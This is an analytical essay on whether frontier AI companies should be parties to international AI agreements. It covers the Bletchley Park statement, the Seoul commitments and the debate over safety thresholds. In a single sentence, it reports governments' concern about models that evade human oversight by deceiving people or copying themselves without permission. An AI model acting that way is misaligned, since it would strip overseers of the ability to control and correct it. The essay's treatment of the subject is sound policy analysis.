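# AI Companies as Parties to International AI Agreements

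## What it means for a company to be a party

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Proposals for governing these models internationally were long based on states making the agreements and companies obeying the national laws that followed. Governments departed from this approach in November 2023, when the British government published a statement on safety testing after a summit at Bletchley Park, in England. The statement lists ten company names beside those of the participating governments (Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind count separately). Six months later, for a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations made commitments of their own. People have disagreed since then about whether companies should be parties to international AI agreements, and in what sense of "party".

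### The companies and what governments need from them

The closest thing to an official list of frontier companies is the list of signatories at the AI Seoul Summit. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, includes it with the full text of the commitments in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of the sixteen signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK Government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

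The list of signatories is a rough guide to which companies develop frontier AI. The signatories defined frontier AI by comparison, as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company can drop out of the category simply because its competitors improve. Signing also shows only that a company accepted the terms, not that its models led the field.

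Governments depend on these companies, most directly for access to the models. A public body that wants to test a model for dangerous capabilities before its release needs the developer to grant access. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that governments at Bletchley Park recognised their increasing role in ensuring that such external evaluations take place, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to carry them out. This recognition did not by itself give anyone a right of access to the models. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, notes that when the Trump administration provided in 2026 for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, it made the scheme voluntary and kept the benchmarking process classified. His *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) argues more generally that private firms now make many of the most important decisions: what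 to build, how fast, with what safeguards, and when to release it.

Governments also depend on companies for computing power. Companies train and run frontier models in large data centres full of specialised chips, and Chesterman counts computing and cloud services among the chokepoints that a few firms in a few jurisdictions control. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the United States and China together hold roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so for nearly every other government, most of the relevant hardware is abroad. The Seoul text defines a signatory's "home government" as the government of the country where it has its headquarters, and most governments are not the home government of any frontier company.

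Expertise has moved in the same direction. The machine learning models behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index was tracking. Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) takes this figure as a sign that power is passing from public to private hands. The count is several years old and measures releases rather than people, but it is still a fair indication of who has practical knowledge of these systems.

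Governments can still act. They regulate markets, and the United States has used export controls to restrict other countries' access to advanced chips. But governments mostly cannot examine the models directly, and companies can grant or refuse that access unless a law says otherwise.

### Treaties, parties and voluntary commitments

In international law, "party" has a precise meaning that excludes companies. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since January 1980, sets out the rules by which states make, interpret and end treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". Whether a text is a treaty therefore depends on these conditions and not on its title, so a text called an accord or a declaration can still be a treaty.

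Under the same article, a state becomes a party once it has consented to the treaty and the treaty has taken effect for it. A signature counts as consent only if the treaty says so or the states concerned intended it to. Otherwise, a further step such as ratification is needed. A state that has consented to a treaty not yet in force is a "contracting State" but not yet a party. A state that helped to draw up and adopt the text is a "negotiating State", but even a state does not become a party by doing so.

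A state that is party to a treaty must perform it in good faith (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, article 26) and may not use its domestic law to justify failing to do so (article 27). The parallel rules for agreements involving international organisations allow those organisations to be parties too, but the term covers only intergovernmental bodies, so a corporation does not qualify, however many countries it operates in.

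The Convention does not apply to agreements between states and "other subjects of international law", or to agreements among such subjects, but under article 3 this does not affect whatever legal force those agreements have. The definition of a treaty does not settle whether a company can ever count as a subject of international law, or whether a contract or some other instrument could bind it instead.

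A voluntary commitment is a public undertaking that no court or regulator can enforce as such. Its wording may be as firm as a treaty's. The Seoul signatories "undertake" to develop their models responsibly, and they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. But the text describes these commitments as voluntary. It allows companies to change their approaches if they explain the change publicly, and it contains no penalty, tribunal or complaints procedure. A state that breaches a treaty has broken international law, and the other parties may have legal remedies against it, but the Seoul commitments provide no remedy against a company that departs from them beyond the damage to its reputation.

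States also often make non-binding promises. The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 is non-binding, even though governments adopted it and companies did not. Who signs a text is a separate question from whether it is binding, but an argument about who signs is easily mistaken for one about whether the text is binding.

In everyday usage, a party to an arrangement is anyone it names as making a commitment under it. The sixteen organisations at Seoul were parties in this sense, but not in the sense of the Vienna Convention. The everyday sense is the useful one for a debate about companies, because the legal sense excludes them by definition.

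### Four degrees of participation

Most of what companies do around international agreements does not make them parties, even in the everyday sense of the word. It helps to distinguish four degrees of participation.

Consultation is the least demanding role for a company. An international organisation seeks the company's views or draws on its knowledge, then decides without it. Daugirdas (2026), in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, describes organisations that have taken on private actors as consultants, and others that have admitted them as funders or accredited observers. A company that gives advice has not promised to follow the resulting rules.

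Attending a summit does not commit a company to anything, though the people who attend may well influence what others later agree. On 1 November 2023, leading AI companies joined governments, civil society groups and academics for roundtable discussions at Bletchley Park. Britain published summaries of the discussions as chair of the summit, and the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) carries a notice that the summaries are not a British policy document.

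A company goes further when a political text names it as making a commitment, as at Seoul. A mention alone is not enough, because a text can call on a company to act without the company agreeing to anything. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, the member states of the United Nations committed themselves to a series of actions by 2030, including making their legislation on digital technologies comply with international law. They only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights, a contrast that Chesterman draws out. The Bletchley Park statement on safety testing is a borderline case. It names the companies, which join governments in recognising the importance of working together on tests, but nearly all the specific plans in it belong to governments.

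The remaining degree is a legally enforceable duty. Chesterman singles out the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, as the most notable hard regulation in the field. The Act binds companies within its scope whether or not they agreed to it. Companies therefore need not go through the four degrees in order. A firm can owe an enforceable duty without having attended a summit, and attending summits and signing commitments does not necessarily lead to one.

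Weaker forms of access are long established. Daugirdas cites an estimate by Jonas Tallberg, Thomas Sommerer and Theresa Squatrito that 56 percent of international organisations offered private actors some form of access in 1990, and more than 90 percent did two decades later. "Private actors" includes charities and philanthropic foundations as well as corporations, and "some form of access" may mean only an observer's seat. The estimate does not count organisations in which a company makes a commitment in its own name, which is rarer. It also does not measure influence. Daugirdas remarks that it is easier to show that private actors are present in global governance than to measure their impact.

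That difficulty matters for the main worry about letting companies in, which is regulatory capture. Capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the interests of the regulated industry rather than the public interest. It can happen without bribery, because officials who rely on an industry for information, staff or money may come to see problems as the industry does.

### From Bletchley Park to December 2026

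The current series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments, under which companies were to publish safety frameworks (their policies for measuring and limiting severe risks) before the next summit in France. That summit, renamed the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its statement listed the private sector among the participants (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), but the signatories were 61 countries and regional blocs. The United States and Britain refused to sign, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. In New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted a non-binding declaration, Nolan reported. Leading companies endorsed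 separate voluntary commitments to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages. The United Nations' new scientific panel on AI met for the first time in July. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is national rather than international, and the White House was weighing whether to turn it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. As of December 2026, the Swiss Government plans to host the next summit in Geneva in the first half of 2027.

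There are three views on what place companies should have in international AI agreements. The state-centric view is that only states should make the agreements, and should apply them to companies through national law. Another is that companies should sign as well, since they hold the models, computing power and expertise on which any agreement would depend. The third is that letting companies help make the rules invites regulatory capture, because they will skew the rules in their own favor. This concern is compatible with either of the other views, since it can be a reason to keep companies out altogether or to let them sign only on terms that someone else has written.

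## What companies agreed to at Bletchley Park and Seoul

### Promises to London and Washington

The leading companies had made promises to individual governments before any international text named them. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". This wording is fairly loose, since a company could arguably satisfy it by giving British researchers priority access to a model already on sale. Sunak did not mention testing before release.

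A month later seven American companies made a longer set of promises to the White House. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

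The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. The companies agreed to have insiders and outside experts probe their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to work towards sharing information about risks. They would protect the weights of unreleased models (a trained system's numerical parameters) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on harms to society, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then released. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

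The White House text gave governments no role in testing the models, and no company promised in it to stop at any level of danger. The Bletchley Park statement later addressed government testing, and the Seoul commitments addressed when companies would stop.

### The Bletchley Park statement on testing

The statement of 2 November 2023 lists ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. It also lists the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Google and Google DeepMind. China is not listed, although it had joined the summit's general declaration on AI risks the day before.

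The document's full title is "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes", which makes it the host's account of what the participants in a meeting had concluded. The published text has no signature block. Some of the press nevertheless treated it as a signed agreement. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* listed governments that had "signed" it and noted that China was not a signatory. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) was more careful and reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

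The verbs in the UK Government text show how little the companies undertook in it.

| Who | Verb | What |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, companies included | "have recognised", "acknowledged", "welcomed" | The importance of collaborating on tests for national security, safety and societal risks |
| Developers | "have responsibility to" | Devise and conduct safety testing, and find technical means of reducing risks |
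| Governments | "recognise their increasing role" | Seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their own countries |
| Governments | "plan", "will plan to" | Invest in public testing capability, share results, work towards common standards |
| United Kingdom | "has launched" | The AI Safety Institute |

The statement contains no sentence about what companies alone will do. They are included among the participants, who "will look to expand their cooperation" with other countries and share an ambition to put the session's outcomes into practice. The statement gives developers a responsibility to run their own tests, which they were already doing. It does not contain the words "agree", "commit" or "access".

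Sunak described the same document in much stronger terms, announcing in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that governments and companies had reached "a landmark agreement" and would work together on testing new models before their release. The text partly supports this description. It says that tests of harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", but it says so in a passage about the role of governments and does not oblige developers to hand anything over. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, also presented the outcome as a plan that countries and companies had "agreed". It quoted Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

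Sunak also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI among those that had agreed. This would be a real and valuable undertaking by the companies, but it is not in the statement. If anything, the statement favours a different arrangement, in which each government looks to evaluations of models developed in its own country. For most of the named companies, that is the US government. Other governments remain responsible for protecting their citizens from models deployed in their countries, and may receive test results from the country of origin where sharing is safe and appropriate.

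The gap between what was said and what was published affected how people later judged the companies. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* described a multilateral agreement for developers "to submit their models to testing". By the following spring, journalists were reporting that some developers had not given the access agreed at Bletchley Park. The published statement contains no promise to give that access, whatever the companies told Sunak at the summit.

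### The Seoul commitments

In the text that Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024, by contrast, the companies themselves "undertake" and "commit". All the companies named at Bletchley Park agreed to it, as did seven other organisations. One of the seven, Zhipu.ai, was the first Chinese company to accept commitments in this series of summits. The UK government emphasised this in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

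The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined on 7 February 2025. This brought the total to twenty companies. The Chinese company DeepSeek was not among them.

The text sets only one deadline, for publishing a safety framework, and the last four signatories joined three days before it. The signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices, which consists of the eight White House commitments, shortened but in their original order. Korean and Emirati organisations thus took on promises that American companies had first made to their own government. The text omits the White House provision that the promises would last until regulation replaced them.

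The rest of the text, which AGORA reproduces, consists of three outcomes and eight numbered paragraphs. Outcome 1 is that organisations identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models, and it takes up the first five paragraphs:

- Paragraph I is about assessment. Companies will assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They should take into account what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work, and the results of evaluations, including those by independent testers and home governments.
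- Under paragraph II, companies set thresholds, the points at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They will also monitor how close a model is to a breach. They should explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations.
- Paragraph III has companies explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights.
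- Paragraph IV deals with a model that meets or exceeds a threshold. Companies will set out a process in advance, and will continue to develop or deploy the model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the line. If safeguards cannot achieve this, they commit not to develop or deploy it at all.
- Paragraph V is a promise to keep investing in the ability to do all this.

Outcome 2 is that organisations are accountable. Its only paragraph, VI, covers internal arrangements. Companies agree to adhere to the first five paragraphs, assign people to the work and give them enough resources, but the paragraph does not make companies accountable to anyone outside.

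Outcome 3 is that organisations are "appropriately transparent" to outsiders. Under paragraph VII they will publish how they are implementing the commitments, but they may withhold information that would increase risk if released, and sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would do harm out of proportion to its benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including home governments, "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII commits them to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its framework, so a company that involves none of them can comply by saying so.

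The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in these paragraphs, qualifying testing before and during training, the use of outside evaluations, home governments' input on thresholds, and the sharing of details with home governments. Every operative sentence that mentions a home government also uses "should", whereas most of the companies' own tasks come under "will". The text therefore commits companies more firmly to what they do alone than to what they do with governments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) addressed one of the resulting gaps eight months after the summit.

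The companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve in the future", provided that the companies publish the change and their reasons. Read narrowly, this lets a company improve its tests or adjust a threshold as the science develops. But the paragraphs listed in brackets include paragraph IV, so the promise to halt could also be read as an approach that a company may revise. Only the three outcomes would then be fixed, and they are too general to settle any particular case. Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield counted the flexibility as a merit. The flexibility probably made signing easier, and some of it was unavoidable because the field's tests were so immature.

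### A model reaches its maker's biological-weapons threshold

A hypothetical example shows how the paragraphs fit together. An American company is training a new model. Like those of many developers, its safety framework includes a biological-weapons threshold, which a model reaches if it could substantially help someone with basic scientific training produce a dangerous pathogen.

The company wrote that threshold itself. Under paragraph II it should have sought input from trusted actors, including the American government as appropriate, but it was free to reject that input. The threshold should also align with international agreements that the United States has joined. The obvious one is the Biological Weapons Convention, but it is of little practical help because states wrote it in the early 1970s to ban the weapons, and it does not specify how much assistance from a computer program is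 too much.

Partway through training, the company's staff test the model. They could have waited until training was over, because the company decides whether testing "before and during training" is appropriate. Volunteers who use the model plan the laboratory work far better than volunteers who have only a search engine, so the staff conclude that the model has reached the threshold. If a government institute had run its own tests and reached a different conclusion, the company should have considered the institute's results, but the text has no rule for deciding whose results prevail. Under the text's definitions, it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, but they do not specify who should be able to do so.

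The company does not have to stop at this point, because a threshold marks risks that are intolerable *unless adequately mitigated*. It turns to the safeguards it described under paragraph III. It trains the model to refuse questions about pathogens, adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and tightens security around the weights. These measures do not change the model's underlying knowledge. If the company then judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, paragraph IV allows it to continue training and release the model. Two companies could find the same capability in their models and reach opposite decisions, both in full compliance, because one has more confidence in its filter.

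If the filter proves easy to evade and the staff can find no remedy, the company has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. This is the strongest promise in either text, but it applies only if the company finds that safeguards "cannot be applied" to keep the risk below the threshold. The text does not define "deploy", so it is unclear whether the company may let its engineers use the model internally. It is also unclear whether the company must delete the weights or may keep them until someone invents a better filter.

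The company can also conclude that its threshold was too cautious and raise it. The clause on evolving approaches permits this if the company publishes the change and its reasons. There is no waiting period, and no government has to approve the change.

Finally, the company decides whom to tell. Publishing details of how a model helps with pathogens could clearly increase risk, so paragraph VII lets the company withhold them from the public. The company should share them with the American government as appropriate, but it has no deadline for doing so. It has no particular duty to inform Britain, India or Brazil, though people there may soon be using the model. Under the Bletchley Park statement, governments plan to share evaluation results with countries where developers will deploy the models. Other governments could therefore receive a warning if the company chose to send it to the American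 government and the American government chose to pass it on.

So the company makes every decision in the sequence, and the home government advises and may receive information. The arrangement still has some value, because staff, competitors and journalists can hold a company to a threshold it has published. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety", though the public can judge only on what the company discloses.

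Another difficulty is that the text defines frontier AI relative to other models. If competitors move ahead, the model in this example falls outside the commitments on a literal reading, even though it is just as useful to someone making a weapon.

### What the texts lack

Neither text assigns anyone to check what companies do. Paragraph VI leaves each company to ensure adherence through its internal governance, and paragraph VIII allows outside scrutiny but does not require it. No secretariat collects the safety frameworks, compares them or follows up on late ones. The list of signatories is a page on the British government's website, and the four additions of February 2025 became known through a document update. The governments published no conditions for joining.

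The Seoul text has no penalty for breaking the commitments and no procedure for leaving them. A treaty usually sets out how a state can withdraw, so that the other parties know whether it is still bound. The Seoul commitments have no term, review date or notice period. If a signatory publishes nothing after its first framework, outsiders cannot tell whether it has withdrawn, stopped complying or changed its approach. The White House commitments did have an intended end point.

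Several of the experts quoted in the British government's announcement saw the text as a beginning. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the summits' scientific report, wrote that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, thought it helped lay a foundation for domestic regulation. Yi Zeng, a researcher in Beijing, pointed to a more technical weakness. The sixteen organisations had just agreed to write their own thresholds, and he said thresholds need to be "interoperable" across companies.

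### The states' promise of shared thresholds

Governments made a promise at Seoul that might have remedied this. On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, civil society and academia "to identify thresholds" at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit.

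In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Under Paragraph II, companies align their thresholds with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party, so thresholds set by states might have constrained those set by companies, at least if the states had put them in something that counted as an agreement. China took part in the summit but did not join the ministers' statement, so Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company, had committed to setting thresholds while its home government was not part of the plan to set common ones.

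The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* in 2024 and, with outside researchers, surveyed experts that autumn. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, out of 379 invited, on 98 statements. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them and that governments should be able to enforce them. They also saw a risk that companies would underestimate dangers, deliberately or otherwise, to stay below a threshold. They disagreed about how to justify any particular threshold and how many there should be. The survey did not include a question on whether thresholds were a good idea, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, so it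 may overstate support for them. Even so, the experts' preferences differ greatly from the Seoul text, under which companies alone set the thresholds and nobody enforces them.

On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute held a session whose programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cited the ministers' ambition. Regulators and engineers from the nuclear and aviation industries joined staff from Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, American aviation rules set the acceptable chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight-hour, but participants doubted that anyone could yet calculate such a figure for AI, because the systems are so new and there are so few incidents to learn from. The organisers listed open questions, including how to measure risk and what should happen when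 a model crosses a threshold, but did not produce a proposal for states to adopt.

In the Paris summit statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories "note the voluntary commitments" made at the earlier summits but set no thresholds. Perrigo (2025), in *AI regulation takes backseat Paris summit*, reported that red lines were meant to be defined in Paris and that the final statement did not mention significant AI risks. That last claim is slightly too strong, because the signatories promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", though they did not mention weapons or loss of human control. The companies' frameworks were not on the official programme. They were presented in hotels around the city, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI.

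In August 2025 Schuett and colleagues still found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how anyone should set them. The new company commitments made at New Delhi in February 2026 covered usage data and language testing, not thresholds. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that people had discussed national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. Companies have continued to sign general principles. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles. The ministers' plan for thresholds appears to have lapsed without any government formally abandoning it, so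 companies have no common international standard for setting their own.

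## The case for agreements between states alone

Most early proposals for AI treaties assume, without arguing for it, that companies should not be parties. Supporters of this view did not have to defend it until 2023, when governments began naming companies in summit texts, and the best arguments for it date from that year or later.

### Treaty proposals before 2023

*Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), by Grant Wilson of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, proposed a binding treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. Wilson considered only bioengineering an immediate danger. The parties would be states, since existing law left any country "more or less free" to develop these technologies without practical safeguards. They would have to exercise precaution, restricting dangerous activities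 before anyone had proved them harmful, and a body of experts would make decisions. The treaty would also cover the regulation of scientists, laboratory security and the oversight of scientific publication. Companies would have no separate place in the treaty, which would presumably apply to them as employers of scientists and owners of laboratories.

Wilson did anticipate one later argument by pointing out the conflict of interest in letting scientists regulate themselves. Wilson's example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Opponents had sued to stop it, and the courts struggled to deal with a remote but enormous risk that CERN's own scientists had assessed. The same reasoning applies, with far more money at stake, to a company that writes its own safety thresholds.

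In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) considered a possible arms race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. They proposed a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" to make a beneficial AGI more likely. The United Nations would sponsor the treaty and its member states would ratify it, according to *Optimising society to constrain risk of war*. The race they described had "multiple actors", which could include companies. A company cannot ratify a treaty, so its government would have to hold it to the terms.

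*Optimising society to constrain risk of war* prefers a Universal Global Peace Treaty, which Draper and Bhaneja proposed in 2019 and Carayannis and Draper took up again in 2022. This proposal hardly concerns developers. If the danger is that states will go to war over a very powerful AI, or using one, then states must be the ones to promise peace. Such a treaty affects a company only by changing what its government wants from it.

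Olivia Erdélyi, a lawyer, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, were more interested in institutions than in prohibitions. In 2018 they proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, an intergovernmental body that would serve as a forum and set standards. Its members would be obliged to cooperate with one another, and governments would use its standards when writing their own rules for companies. In the revised version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they accepted that an existing body such as the OECD might do the job instead. Others were already asking whether one central organisation was a good idea. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) drew on the history of other international regimes to examine that question. Simon Chesterman, who later became a critic of state-centred thinking, used the International Atomic Energy Agency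 (IAEA) as a model for an international AI agency in a 2021 article.

### What the proposals assumed

These authors disagreed about a lot, but most assumed that states control the technology or could easily take control of it, that national law covers anyone else involved, and that the agreement can be modeled on arms control treaties.

All of this was reasonable at the time, because the AI that diplomats were discussing was mostly military. States that belong to a convention on inhumane conventional weapons began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and a group of government experts has met on the subject every year since 2017, as Chesterman recounts. Governments are the buyers and users of weapons and often pay for the research, so an agreement between governments covers nearly everyone who matters. In 2017, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan recommended that American security officials study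 which uses of AI to restrict by treaty, and gave the example of a dead man's switch for nuclear weapons, which no company owns.

Precedents also supported agreements between states alone. Governments had built the first nuclear weapons and then negotiated the treaties that limited their spread. The chemical industry was private, but states still brought it under an international ban by passing national laws. In 2013, no one was close to building AGI, and someone drafting a treaty had no particular reason to expect that a handful of companies would build it first.

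The assumption about control has held up least well. Private investment in AI was eighteen times greater in 2022 than in 2013, according to *Silicon Sovereigns*. About 70 percent of new PhDs in AI now go into industry, up from about 20 percent two decades ago. In 2021 the American government allocated 1.5 billion dollars to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, May 2023) described AI development as the work of a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe that could operate across many jurisdictions.

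But none of this shows that national law cannot reach companies. Tallberg and colleagues concluded only that regulation, too, would have to cross borders. A company with thousands of employees and large data centres is in some respects easier for a government to find than a scientist with a laboratory. The arms-control model fits a ban on a dangerous activity fairly well, but it has less to offer on products that hundreds of millions of people use at work.

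A few authors gave companies a larger role. Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted industry and universities to join governments in their proposed organisation, because regulators "generally lack both expertise and resources" to manage complex fields alone. They described modern regulation as something that governments and other groups create together, and thought companies would benefit from seeing it as an opportunity. They compared their plan with that of Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach, who had proposed "governance coordination committees" at the national or international level, depending on the issue. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield moved further from the usual model in 2019. They argued that competition could push developers to spend too little on safety, and looked at how developers might cooperate to avoid this. Some authors therefore saw companies as a necessary part of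 the solution well before Bletchley Park, but none of them proposed a treaty with companies as parties.

### What only states can do

The case for leaving agreements to states rests on powers that companies lack, most obviously the power to make law. A company can promise to test its own models, but it cannot require its competitors to do the same, and a competitor that refuses may gain from the others' caution. A state can pass a statute that requires them all to test. States can also make binding law with one another, and they have begun to do so on AI. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced a Framework Convention that GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) calls the first binding international treaty on AI.

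Law also needs penalties, and governments can impose them by fining a company, withdrawing its licence or prosecuting its managers. Companies that sign a pledge together can do little more than complain if one of them ignores it.

Governments can also control the supply of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) pointed out that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on only one to three companies, while each item of nuclear equipment controlled through the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposed that a government allow only developers that accept oversight to accumulate the chips needed for the largest training runs. States would also agree to supply advanced chips only to countries whose regulation an international agency had certified. These rules would need to cover only five to ten very large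 companies.

Belfield acknowledged that chips would become a weaker means of control if developers learned to get the same capabilities from much less computing power, or to spread training over many small sites. A treaty based on chips would need regular revision, and states are slow to revise treaties.

Another argument for agreements between states alone is accountability. Citizens can vote out a government over the limits on AI it accepts or rejects, whereas a company's directors answer mainly to shareholders, most of whom bought their shares for reasons other than AI safety. This argument is good within a democracy but weaker internationally. Some of the most important governments, China's above all, do not face competitive elections, and a voter in Kenya has no say in what the US government permits. Agreements between states can also leave out most states. In 2024 the United Nations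 looked at seven major international AI initiatives and found that only the seven members of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, had joined all of them, while more than a hundred countries had joined none.

Many developing countries still prefer agreements led by states, because these at least give them a formal seat. During negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, China and the G77, a large coalition of developing countries, insisted that states must lead the process and that all states must participate equally. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 went further and treated countries as the only proper participants in international cooperation on AI, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025). A government with no frontier AI company of its own has an obvious reason to resist negotiations that include American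 firms alongside the American government.

### Binding companies without their signature

About two months before the Bletchley Park summit, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) set out a plan for how states could use these powers to bind companies everywhere without any company signing anything. Under this approach, which the paper called jurisdictional certification, an international body would certify countries and leave the companies in them to national regulators.

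The model for agreements between states alone is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground a plane. National regulators enforce the international standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration decides that a country's supervision falls short of them, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Because it judges the country's system rather than the individual airline, even an airline with excellent safety practices has good reason to want a competent regulator at home.

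For AI, the scheme would work as follows:

1. A group of states sets up an International AI Organization. (The name is the one Erdélyi and Goldsmith had used, but the body has a different job.) It writes minimum safety standards together with national regulators and companies.
2. Each participating state turns the standards into national law. In the version Trager and colleagues sketched, a developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the single arithmetic steps in which people measure the computing that goes into a model. The developer itself would need a licence, and so would any data centre with more than about a thousand advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.
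3. The organisation audits the state. It checks whether the laws exist and also whether the authorities can reliably enforce them, much as the Financial Action Task Force does with laws against money laundering. If the state passes, the organisation certifies it.
4. Certified states close their markets to products that involve AI from uncertified countries. The ban covers more than the AI itself. If a car maker used an uncertified country's model in designing a car, the car would be barred too.
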